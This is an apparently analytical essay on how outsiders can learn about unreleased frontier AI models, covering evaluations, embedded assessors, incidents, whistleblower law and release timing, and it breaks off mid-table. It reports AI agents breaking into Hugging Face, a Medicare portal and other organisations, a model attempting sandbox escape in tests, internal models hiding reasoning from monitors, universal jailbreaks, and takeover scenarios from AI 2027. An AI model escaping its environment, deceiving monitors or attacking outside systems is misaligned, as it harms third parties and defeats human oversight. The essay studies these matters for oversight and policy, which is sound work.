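A dangerous-capability score can show what a model is able to do without safeguards, or what it will do for a user after the company has added them. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, from the research group FAR.AI, argues for always reporting both.

The researchers gave four models questions that measure dangerous knowledge of chemistry but are harmless enough not to trigger the models' safety filters. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone trying to make a chemical weapon might send.

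| Model | Correct answers to knowledge questions | Dangerous requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

If OpenAI had reported only the knowledge scores, GPT-4o and o1 would have looked equally dangerous, although GPT-4o was far more willing to help. Reporting only refusals would have made o1 look about as safe as Gemini 1.5 Pro, but o1 knew much more, so a thief who stole it and removed its safeguards would have gained more than from Gemini. The test was only a demonstration, and the researchers had no access to versions without safeguards, so they used the knowledge questions as a substitute. The models are now old, and FAR.AI's survey of what companies report is equally out of date.

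The argument is stronger for unreleased models. Employees may be using versions that refuse nothing, so results with safeguards would be a poor measure of the risk inside the company. Anthropic came close to following the advice in June, when it published results for both Mythos 5 and the more restricted Fable 5. But it published them on the day of release, and no rule requires a company to publish either kind of result while a model is still internal.

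### What companies publish by choice, and who can check it

Several of the most informative voluntary disclosures are figures that only the company can calculate. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates the share of the company's AI research that Claude "leads" under human supervision. The estimate rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, which outsiders can't see. The trend may well be real, but outsiders can't verify it.

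On November 22, OpenAI published its own measure of progress in a post by Jakub Pachocki, *Perplexity and Intelligence*. A model's perplexity on a text is 1 divided by the geometric average of the probabilities it gave to each word that actually came next. If a model gives one word a probability of 1/2 and the next a probability of 1/8, the geometric average is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4. A model that predicts the text better has a lower perplexity.

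A common scale of this kind could let a company show how far ahead its best internal model was without revealing how it had built it. InfoCom reports that OpenAI published the figures to help create a shared measure of progress. OpenAI wants developers to prove that their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to pass an agreed limit, and it suggests that the first limit should depend on how well people can monitor the models. But the scores are hard to compare between companies, and they can't show whether a model has reached a particular threshold, because a model could become slightly better at predicting text and much better at breaking into networks.

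Safety requirements are no easier to check from outside. OpenAI's November 18 post on managing risk described its safeguards from training to release. The Chinese news site ITHome reports that the company has a "Control Room" that can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of a command. Once a model is deployed internally, employees can connect it to the wider internet and to the company's code and Slack messages, so OpenAI relies more on real-time monitoring. These details are useful, but nobody outside the company can time the shutdown or see how often the monitoring fails.

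OpenAI had gone further in September, arguing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally this would be a safety case, a full argument from evidence that an activity is safe enough, as in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI called this an aspiration and doubted that AI could match the rigour of those industries yet. If companies published such documents, even in part, the public could learn about a model while it was still in training.

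OpenAI's *Path to Astra* is easier to check, because customers got the model soon afterwards. People can test whether Astra refuses dangerous requests, and approved cybersecurity users can test some of the abilities that led OpenAI to call it Critical. Neither group can confirm how long the company paused training or what its staff did with the model before release.

For models that stay internal, outsiders have to rely on someone with access. For example, readers of METR's review of Anthropic's Risk Report can't see the evidence they would need to decide whether METR or Anthropic was right. Charnock and colleagues also describe a broader METR report, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. That report was the first assessment of internal risk to cover several companies, and it is probably the best evidence so far that companies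 will accept this kind of check.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to bring in independent evaluators with the same access as employees, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do so too. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, named four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers' controls, whether hard tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse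 models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but will also publish its findings.

Critics soon compared this with Altman's promise. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who thought the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four groups could really talk to employees. If an employee OpenAI hasn't pre-approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx also noted that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack. OpenAI's models can have access to it during internal deployment, so in this respect the company may trust its models more than it trusts their assessors.

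OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It presents the programme as part of its commitments under the White House accord. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this plausible but noted that the company hadn't mentioned Altman's stronger pledge. He welcomed the programme and praised the choice of assessors, but insisted that it didn't amount to employee-level access.

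Apollo's publication terms are better than METR's were for GPT-5.6 Sol, when OpenAI could have blocked some of METR's conclusions. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the missing evidence affects what readers can judge. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report that too, so readers would at least know that something was missing.

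These first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards, and none of the published descriptions includes judging whether a model has reached a dangerous capability threshold. So by spring 2027 the public may know whether OpenAI's unreleased models have tried to get around their monitors, but not how good those models are at breaking into a network or designing a pathogen.

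## What reaches the public through incidents, insiders and published results

Developers don't control everything that outsiders learn about their unreleased models. A model may break into another organisation's computers during a test, or an employee may talk to a reporter. Companies also publish work done with models that nobody else can use, and readers can infer things about those models that the company never stated.

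### How long the incidents of 2026 took to come out

On July 21, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face. It said that GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to customers, had acted together with "an even more capable pre-release model", which the public hadn't heard of. A week later, the company explained that this second model was an internal research prototype it had never intended to release. Without the break-in, the public might not have learned that the prototype existed.

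The table below gives the dates for this incident and three others. A dash marks an unknown date.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When authorities were told | When the public knew | Delay from event to public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 19 | By July 16 | July 16, and OpenAI's part on July 21 | 5 days, or 10 for OpenAI's part |
| OpenAI, Australian Medicare portal | June 19 | By August 12 | September 10 | September 24 | 97 days |
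| Anthropic, three organisations | From April | Second half of July | — | July 30 | 91–120 days for the earliest |
| Google | May | — | — | September | 93–152 days |

Hugging Face discovered the July attack itself. By July 16 it had told law enforcement and the public, without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on July 19 and informed Hugging Face the next day, according to OpenAI's technical report, as cited in Avcioglu (2026), *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*. OpenAI's first announcement credited its own security team with discovering the activity internally. That may be true, but Hugging Face had published a notice three days before OpenAI detected the activity.

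OpenAI had missed an earlier chance to react. Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, report that models under test had reached the open internet by May 26 and that one of the company's teams noticed. The public didn't learn that OpenAI's models could get out of their test environment until 56 days after that date. The outside investigators, METR and Redwood Research, didn't cover the earlier escape because OpenAI asked them to look only at July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*.

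In the Medicare case, OpenAI was the first to notice, but only in hindsight. On June 19, Australian time, an internal agent without the usual safeguards got into a government portal for health statistics while researching medical spending. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, after reviewing billions of past test and training runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, which runs the portal, on September 10. These dates are public because the government released nearly 100 pages of emails and texts in November at a senator's request, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

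Up to 54 of the 97 days passed before OpenAI knew, and at least 29 more passed before it told the agency. The public heard 14 days later. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* gives 84 days instead of 83 because it counts from June 18, the American date.

The Australian government was responsible for part of the delay in the last two weeks. The email went to an inbox that staff checked once a day, the agency took until September 15 to confirm the flaw, and the Prime Minister's office heard on September 19. The agency's security chief had meanwhile planned to ask OpenAI to publish nothing without the government's agreement. OpenAI published reports on six other cases of misbehaviour on September 16 but left this one out, apparently because its reporting framework handles cases that affect a third party more slowly. Outsiders are therefore likely to hear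 last about the incidents that matter most to them.

Anthropic's incidents were also discovered after the fact. *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents* (Asianet Newsable) reports that a review prompted by the Hugging Face attack found three cases in which Claude models had reached real systems from misconfigured tests. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) lists the models as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, so at least one was unreleased. It is unclear who first found Google's incident or whether it involved an unreleased model.

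The public therefore knows much of what it does because Hugging Face noticed the July break-in. A spokesperson told Information Age that OpenAI began the review that found the Medicare incident after the break-in (*OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). The break-in also prompted Anthropic's review. If Hugging Face had missed it, the other cases might still be undiscovered in the companies' logs.

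An incident can be more convincing than a test score because the model has used its ability against a real target, but it doesn't establish which threshold the model has crossed. OpenAI's prototype worked alongside GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had placed below Critical, and the company later named Astra as its first Critical model. Outsiders can't check whether the prototype should have been named first. Incidents also wouldn't reveal every dangerous ability. A model that could help design a pathogen might leave no trace on anyone else's computers.

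The number of incidents the public still hasn't heard about is hard to estimate because people count different things. OpenAI had described six by mid-September, according to Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company on November 16 and called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Axios reported in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents.

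The last figure is less alarming than it sounds because it includes failed attempts, and some of the tests were designed to make a model misbehave. In one such set of tests, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs. At that rate, about 670,000 runs would produce 10,000 attempts, and the companies do hundreds of thousands of runs or more. Most of the incidents may have affected nobody outside the companies, but the public can't tell which ones did.

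### What employees told Axios

*Scoop — AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), published on November 24, came much closer to describing a threshold crossed in secret. It cited more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic. They said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. Recent advances in mathematics, science, cybersecurity and AI research had made the models difficult, and perhaps impossible, to control in internal tests. The most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or gave monitors a misleading version of it. Mills adds that no internal model has yet far surpassed people in virtually every field.

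Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models inside the companies, and whether to train new ones at all. One option was to give outsiders access only through products for business, science and mathematics. Business Today also reports the researchers' warning that internal testing and use would still carry risks. People who expect the threshold to be crossed in secret have predicted a similar arrangement, but those who favour it now do so because they are worried about safety.

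OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that it might hold models back even at a cost, and that it had delayed pre-training for a recent model to improve security. Neither company disputed in its reply that the unreleased models are far more powerful. Exame (2026) notes that neither has announced a decision to withhold its whole next generation of models. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra a week earlier and began adding a new version of GPT-6.2 Sol to ChatGPT the day before the article came out.

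The article has no benchmark scores, dangerous-capability results or independent measurements of the gap. "Far more powerful" could mean a few months of ordinary progress or several years. The evidence readers could check, such as the Hugging Face attack and some mathematical results, was already public. Readers also can't tell how many of the sources had used the models. An employee who fears that executives will put profit first has a reason to describe a model in the most worrying terms. A rumour that the companies' secret models are extraordinary wouldn't obviously hurt the companies, and Anthropic's shares had begun trading five days before the article.

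Two dozen sources are still a lot, and their account is hard to reconcile with Shlegeris's estimate that a job at a frontier company puts someone only about 2.5 months ahead of a well-informed outsider. Both could be right if the gap widened in the autumn, or if few employees can use the strongest models. The article is good evidence that people inside the companies disagree about release, but much weaker evidence about the size of the capability gap. It doesn't identify any threshold that a particular unreleased model has crossed.

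### What a proof can show about an unreleased model

Mathematics is the only field where outsiders have been able to examine some of an unreleased model's best work in full. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how prime numbers are distributed, and mathematicians often call it the most important unsolved problem in mathematics.

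Alpöge wrote the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The code runs to 17 million lines, so no person could have read it in a day. But nobody needed to, because the volunteers who checked it only had to rule out a few ways in which a program can appear to prove something it doesn't. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how they did this:

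1. They used a statement of the hypothesis that experts had already vetted, from Mathlib, the standard library of mathematics in Lean.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem at the end of the code was exactly the Mathlib statement and not an easier one.
4. Several separate programs checked the logic. Two of these come with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false argument.

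The communities certified the proof on November 21. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also checked all 175,187 files and found no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on November 22. Its prize rules require publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years, so the listing isn't a reason to doubt the proof.

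Outsiders know much less about the model. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge's announcement didn't say which version of Claude he had used. Mills describes it as an unreleased research version. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that he steered the work towards a promising approach and that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof shows what a leading mathematician and the model could do together. Nobody outside Anthropic can easily tell how a weaker mathematician would have done with the same model, or how Alpöge would have done with a public one.

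Alpöge says the discovery came late on November 15, and the public learned of it within five days. He suggests that he waited for Anthropic's share launch before publishing. The work took about six weeks, according to Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem*, which cites the BBC. If he used the same version of the model throughout, it was in internal use by early October.

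In August, an Anthropic employee told an unreleased model to make a real attempt at the Riemann hypothesis. The model worked for about a day and a half, split the task among 60 agents and tried 650 ideas, according to Yeniçağ's *Matematiğin 150 yıllık dev kilitlerinden birine yapay zekâ eli değdi*. It made some progress but didn't find a proof. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) recalls that Anthropic said at the time it didn't expect those methods to lead to one. Three months later there was a proof. The change may be due to a better model, a better idea from Alpöge or much more computing power. Whatever the explanation, the insiders' forecast was a poor guide, which supports the argument that developers may not recognise what their models are about to do.

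OpenAI's results are more numerous and less certain. On October 6, the company published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, many with Lean proofs (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (The Next Web, 2026) reports OpenAI's warning that manuscripts without Lean proofs could contain errors. Even the Lean proofs may take longer to confirm than Alpöge's did, because someone may have to check that the code for each result states the problem correctly. Alpöge's theorem was already in Mathlib in a form that experts trusted.

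OpenAI claimed in September that the same model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the flow of fluids. Many mathematicians find the result credible, but no one has formally recognised it. ETV Bharat reports that OpenAI used 10,000 agents and spent millions of dollars on it. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University says that OpenAI followed the route that he and Alpöge were already taking. Others accuse the company of using unpublished research that mathematicians had shared with its tools, which OpenAI strongly denies. Neither dispute affects whether the solution is correct, but if the main idea came from people, the solution is weaker evidence of what the model could do by itself.

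None of this proves a dangerous capability. Exame makes the related point that the Riemann proof is evidence about a specific piece of mathematics, not about the model's safety in other uses. Mathematics also suits AI unusually well, because a model can make thousands of attempts and a program will reject the bad ones. Hacking is somewhat similar, since an attacker can quickly see whether an attack has worked. A strong mathematical result is therefore a better reason to worry about hacking than about biological weapons, where testing an idea may take weeks in a laboratory. It is a reason to ask for the model's cybersecurity results, but it can't replace them.

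A proof may also be a sign of progress towards automated AI research, which needs some of the same long chains of reasoning. But it doesn't show that the model meets Anthropic's threshold for such research.

Companies' choices about what to publish also bias the evidence, so the public gets the best evidence about unreleased models in the fields where those models are least dangerous. A company can publicize a proof about prime numbers, but if an unreleased model made an equally large advance in virology, the company would have good reasons to withhold the details.

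### How far the law protects employees who speak

Employees who spoke to Axios probably had little legal protection. SB 53 protects whistleblowers (Jacobs, 2025, *California becomes first state to require AI companies to disclose safety protocols*), but the law's text limits who qualifies and whom they can tell.

The law protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company is breaking the law or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The company can't punish them for reporting or use a contract to stop them. Large developers must also let them report anonymously inside the company. The law doesn't protect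 disclosures to journalists.

Suppose an engineer who maintains a company's training computers sees that a new model has passed a weapons test. SB 53 probably doesn't cover the engineer, but it does cover the colleague who ran the test, who could tell the attorney general. If the company has good safeguards, though, the crossing may not count as a specific and substantial danger. Keeping it secret isn't an offence in itself either, unless the company promised in its own framework to announce it. Even a valid report might not reach the public, since the attorney general is only required to publish anonymised totals once a year.

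Other laws fill some of the gaps. California protects employees generally when they report suspected lawbreaking to the government. Anthropic's staff gained another protection when the company listed its shares, because federal law bars listed companies from punishing employees who report suspected securities fraud to the authorities. That would help someone who knew that Anthropic had misled investors about a model, but not someone who only thought the model was dangerous.

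Outside testers also know a good deal about unreleased models, but they depend on the companies for access. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, says in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that developers give this access voluntarily, so testers "have to stay on their good side". A tester who leaked a result might never be given another model to test.

### What buildings, electricity and job adverts can show

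Even without inside contacts, an outsider can use satellite pictures, planning applications and power contracts to get a fair idea of how much computing a developer's data centres could do, and therefore of what the developer could have trained there.

Suppose a data centre draws 100 megawatts and each chip, with its share of the cooling, needs 1.4 kilowatts. The site can then run about 71,000 chips. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, together they do about 2.9 × 10¹⁹ a second. At that rate, they would take about 40 days to reach 10²⁶ operations, the point at which California's law counts a model as a frontier model. These are round numbers, and the chips' real efficiency could easily change the answer by a factor of two.

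The calculation is most useful for ruling organisations out, because one without access to computing on this scale probably isn't training a frontier model. The calculation is much less useful for showing what a large company is doing, because the same chips could be training a model, running experiments or answering customers' questions. Companies also rent computing from others and may spread one training run over several sites. When Anthropic postponed its pre-training run, it could have put the chips to other work, and someone monitoring its electricity use might not have noticed the change.

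Size is also a poor guide to ability. According to OpenAI's technical report, its prototype in the Hugging Face attack was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, yet OpenAI called the prototype more capable. The company attributes some of the difference in behaviour to training that had made the prototype more persistent and better at working with other agents, changes that a satellite could not have detected.

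Commercial signs have similar limits. A company that quickly expanded its computing capacity while restricting customers' use might be saving chips for internal research, or it might have misjudged demand. Job adverts for biosecurity specialists or people to guard model weights suggest that a company expects to need them, but they don't show whether the dangerous model already exists, since a careful company would hire such people beforehand. A fall in hiring is even harder to interpret. A company might stop recruiting researchers because it had automated its research or because it was short of money.

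## Whether earlier public release would make people safer

While a company withholds a dangerous model, defenders can fix their software and most attackers have to use weaker tools. But the company can also use that time to build a more capable model that the public knows even less about. So people who agree about how dangerous a model is can still disagree about whether delaying its release makes anyone safer.

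### The argument against delay

*Beware delaying public deployment* appeared on the blog AI Futures Notes around the end of June 2026, when the American government was restricting Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Reletter's *AI Futures Research Notes* lists the blog's authors as Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who both worked on *AI 2027*. Lifland probably wrote this post, since he made similar arguments in an interview that August.

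The author worries most about AI systems taking control for their own ends, or a small group using AI to take control. In a simplified scenario, a company uses a model internally to build a more capable one, then releases the new model. If the new model has both the goal of taking over and the ability to do so, it takes over. Otherwise, the company uses it to build the next model, and the cycle repeats.

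The author thinks a safety check before release would come too late, even though the takeover in this story happens after release. By then, the model that did the research has already shaped its successor's goals, so people need to intervene before they let a model run the research. Kwon and Casper start from a similar premise, that internal deployment is "not parallel to external deployment but upstream of it".

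*AI 2027* illustrates how long people could go without seeing harm after their last chance to prevent it. In the scenario, Agent-4 builds a misaligned successor, Agent-5, and by December 2027 the leaders of the AI company and the government defer to it. The killing of humans starts in 2030. In an August podcast, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland put the point of no return at around the end of 2027, so people in the story have about two apparently good years after it.

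A company could refuse to release such a model until it was really safe, but there are reasons to doubt that this would work. A model capable of taking over might also be capable of appearing safe, or of outmanoeuvring the people who decide when to release it. It might escape, or someone might steal it. The company would also face pressure from competitors to release something so useful.

The author thinks delaying public release also has drawbacks. It gives society less time to understand and react to what AI can do, limits the most powerful tools to fewer people, and leaves outside safety researchers studying older systems.

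The author tentatively recommends that nobody delay public release without also slowing development and internal use. The author would have released Claude Mythos soon after training, judging that it posed no significant risk of global catastrophe. The author is also wary of the EU's AI Act, SB 53 and the RAISE Act because they could delay releases. Legal liability for harm could also delay releases while barely affecting internal use, which usually harms nobody directly. The worry about delay seems weaker for SB 53 than for an export ban, because a company about to release a model has normally done most of the work that it must report under the law.

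### What a head start is worth in cybersecurity

If attackers and defenders get a better model on the same day, the attackers may gain more from it. An attacker who has found a flaw needs only a working exploit, while a defender has to write a fix, check that it doesn't break anything, send it out and wait for people to install it.

Researchers at IAPS, the think tank which wrote the guide to internal risk reports, want developers to correct for this through "differential access", or deciding who can use advanced cyber capabilities so that defenders gain an advantage. They recommend stricter limits for more dangerous models, ranging from promoting wide use to allowing access only to a few chosen defenders. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) write in *Beyond Glasswing* that in May 2025 they proposed small coalitions between AI developers and organisations such as Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation.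 All three joined Project Glasswing the following spring.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) treats the release decision as a game. The company first chooses how many weeks defenders will have a new model before attackers get it. Zero weeks means a public release, and an embargo gives the model to neither side. Attackers and defenders then race to exploit or patch the same flaws. Each side attempts one step a week, and its chance of success depends on which model it has. A step with a success rate of *p* takes 1/*p* weeks on average.

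For Mythos Preview, the weekly success rates are 31% for finding a flaw, 26% for writing an exploit, 31% for writing a patch and 37% for testing one. Sending out a tested patch always takes one week. On average, attackers therefore need 1/0.31 + 1/0.26 ≈ 7.1 weeks, and defenders need 1/0.31 + 1/0.31 + 1/0.37 + 1 ≈ 10.2 weeks. The table compares this with cases where one or both sides have only the older Claude Opus 4.6.

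| Who has Mythos Preview | Exploit ready | Patch sent out | Who is first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (embargo) | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks | Attackers, by 1.5 weeks |
| Everyone (public release) | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks | Attackers, by 3.1 weeks |
| Defenders only | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks | Defenders, by 1.5 weeks |

Public release speeds up defenders but leaves them further behind attackers. If only defenders get the model, they release the patch before attackers have an exploit, but the protection is partial because users in the game take an average of nine weeks to install it. On these averages, only about a sixth of users would have the patch when the exploit was ready.

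In the full version, attackers can also work out an exploit by studying the patch. With two flaws, the best head start for Mythos Preview is 24 weeks, which lowers the frequency of attacks from 0.34 under public release to 0.27. With one flaw, the best head start is about 12 weeks. Landolt and colleagues also varied the success rates at random, and some head start was still the best choice in 95% of those runs.

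Their conclusion that defenders should go first is more credible than the number of days they give. GPT-5.1, playing five security experts, estimated the success rates from benchmark results. No public data exist for the cost of delay, so the researchers had to choose a value. Other assumptions may favour either attackers or defenders. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists 44 expected effects of AI on cyber conflict and finds no single answer to whether attack or defence will gain.

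The game also assumes that attackers have nothing better than the older model until the head start ends. But Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt note in *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* that OpenAI released GPT-5.5 within weeks of the Mythos announcement, and that it scored close to Mythos on cyber benchmarks. Open-weight models follow some months later. Anthropic couldn't guarantee defenders 24 weeks unless its rivals also held their models back or had safeguards that attackers couldn't get around.

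The need to test those safeguards is a reason for a short delay. Before GPT-5.6 Sol came out, testers at Britain's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for its cyber abilities "within hours", according to AI Safety Newsletter's *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta*. OpenAI says it dealt with them before the public release. With GPT-5.5, the institute couldn't properly test whether the final safeguards worked, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's word, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). But public release can also reveal weaknesses that official testers miss or dismiss, as it did with Fable 5 in June.

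### How defenders can waste the time

Mozilla used its early access to Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, about ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6. This is the best evidence that a head start can work. But Mozilla has security engineers and can send updates directly to its users. A hospital may have neither the staff to run the model nor a convenient time to switch its systems off to install fixes.

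Ee and Kraprayoon support early access but compare it to quarantine, which gains time but cures no one. China kept Covid-19 out for two years, then suffered a wave of deaths because its vaccines were weaker and too few elderly people had taken them. To avoid a similar result in cybersecurity, they want governments to decide which defenders need help first, pay for tools suited to those defenders, and send engineers to install them. They would start with energy, water, transport and communications, and with software that many sectors share.

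The developers' own programmes do little of this. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt find that federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure seem less involved than large technology firms in Glasswing and OpenAI's equivalent. Both programmes focus on finding flaws, which can make matters worse for an operator that can't fix them quickly. Mythos also costs roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller models, and every new partner is another place where someone could steal or misuse it.

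Supporters of managed access also acknowledge that it delays useful products and divides organisations into those that have the best AI and those that don't. It makes developers' claims harder to check, too. Ee and Kraprayoon mention that outsiders can't easily verify whether Mythos is as important an advance as Anthropic says.

All this supports a delay with a purpose and an end date. If the company can't name the defenders it is waiting for, or those defenders can't use the time, the delay harms the public and does little to protect it.

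### Why biology is different

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls the time between the first dangerous model and widely available copies an "adaptation buffer". She expects it to be limited because the cost of reproducing any given ability falls quickly. An ability that first needs a world-class computing cluster may run on a good gaming chip a couple of years later. To keep a dangerous ability scarce permanently, governments would have to police more and more people and would still fail. She supports short delays and wants governments to use them.

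Nuclear weapons are easier to control than AI because they need enriched uranium. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points out that enforcing those controls has still taken treaties, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation.

Toner's examples of biological defence include screening orders for synthetic DNA, developing broad-spectrum antivirals, stockpiling protective equipment and monitoring for outbreaks. She offers these as a sketch, since she isn't a biosecurity expert. Most would take years. Software companies take about 63 days on average to fix a known flaw, according to data that Landolt and colleagues cite. A six-month delay therefore allows time for several rounds of software fixes, but only a small part of the work on a new antiviral.

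That seems to strengthen the case for caution about release in biology, even though it might suggest that delay is pointless. A delay still denies attackers the model's help for as long as it lasts. Defenders also lose less from it, because they can stockpile masks or screen DNA orders without using the model. They need early warning of the danger, which a company can give without releasing the model.

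The AI Futures author partly agrees. Biological defence probably lags further behind attack than cyber defence does, but a model can more easily refuse dangerous questions in biology without hindering defenders. A company could therefore keep the delay before public release short if its model refuses such questions and the refusals hold up against people determined to defeat them.

### Which harms a delay affects, and when

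The author concedes more to supporters of delay than the title suggests. For deliberate misuse, the author thinks the effect of delay is probably good in the near term, unclear over about one to five years, and probably bad after that. The author also considers never releasing anything that advances the public frontier, so that defenders always have much better models than attackers. This might be the best protection against misuse for some years, but it would be very expensive. If a much stronger model reached the public anyway, society would be less prepared than if public models had improved in small steps.

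The author writes that faster AI research is "plausibly the biggest downside" of early release. A public model would help rivals, bringing dangerous models sooner and shrinking the lead that a careful company could use to slow down. The author guesses that the benefits of early release outweigh this downside but is "far from confident".

The table gives a judgement, based on these arguments, of what happens if a company delays release by some months but continues its internal work.

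| Harm | Over the next few months | Over several years |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Delay helps if defenders have the model | Helps only if defenders have used the time |
| Biological attacks | Delay helps by denying attackers assistance | Helps if governments start building defences early |
| Loss of control | Little effect with current models | Harmful if it hides a rapid acceleration in research |
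| Concentration of power | Small harm | Serious harm if one company gets far ahead |

Much of the disagreement is about which rows and columns matter most. People who expect a major cyberattack next year have good reason to want the delay, while those who expect AI to take over AI research within a few years will worry more about what the company does in the meantime. Landolt and colleagues' game includes no penalty for what the company does during the delay.

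The author's argument about loss of control supports slowing internal work more strongly than it supports earlier release. In July, an unreleased OpenAI prototype took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic has said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. Both support the view that a check at release comes too late for some harms, but they don't show that giving customers the same model earlier would have prevented those harms. Earlier release would help mainly by letting more people notice a problem and press for action, and it is hard to say how often this would work.

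Lifland's interview suggests another reason to focus on internal use. He thinks a misaligned model would usually do better to stay inside its company than to escape. It would have far more computing power there, and as executives and then officials came to rely on it, it could end up directing both. The June post assumes that taking over from inside requires more ability than taking over after release, but the difference may be small if leaders willingly hand over decisions.

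The post seems to have drawn only two direct replies, both short reader comments. One concluded that companies should delay development and internal deployment, in line with the post's subtitle. The other asked why the post focused on takeover by released models when the risk from internal ones was probably much greater. That is a fair objection to the simplified story, in which the takeover comes after release, but it supports the recommendation to slow internal use.

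On concentration of power, Lifland told AXRP that three companies with similar models would be much better than one. But he suspects, though he is unsure, that small leads will matter more as AI gets more capable, because a company two months ahead during very rapid progress would have far better models and get much more out of each chip. If he is right, a delay that does little harm in 2026 could do a lot of harm if the same delay happened later. Limited release reduces the problem only slightly, since Ee and Kraprayoon note that Glasswing's first partners were mostly large American firms.

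### Options between releasing and withholding

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) recommends staged release because it gives society more time to adapt, while the AI Futures author opposes delay partly because it leaves society less time. Both can be right, since time before release helps people prepare only if they know what is coming. A company can therefore help people prepare by telling them more, even if it doesn't change the release date.

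Suppose a company's staff start using a model for AI research on March 1, and the company releases the model with its system card on July 1, 122 days later. If the company's models improve steadily by 15 points a year on Epoch's index, the public is about 5 points behind. The table shows how different changes would affect each gap.

| What the company does differently | Access gap | Knowledge gap | Capability gap |
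|---|---|---|---|
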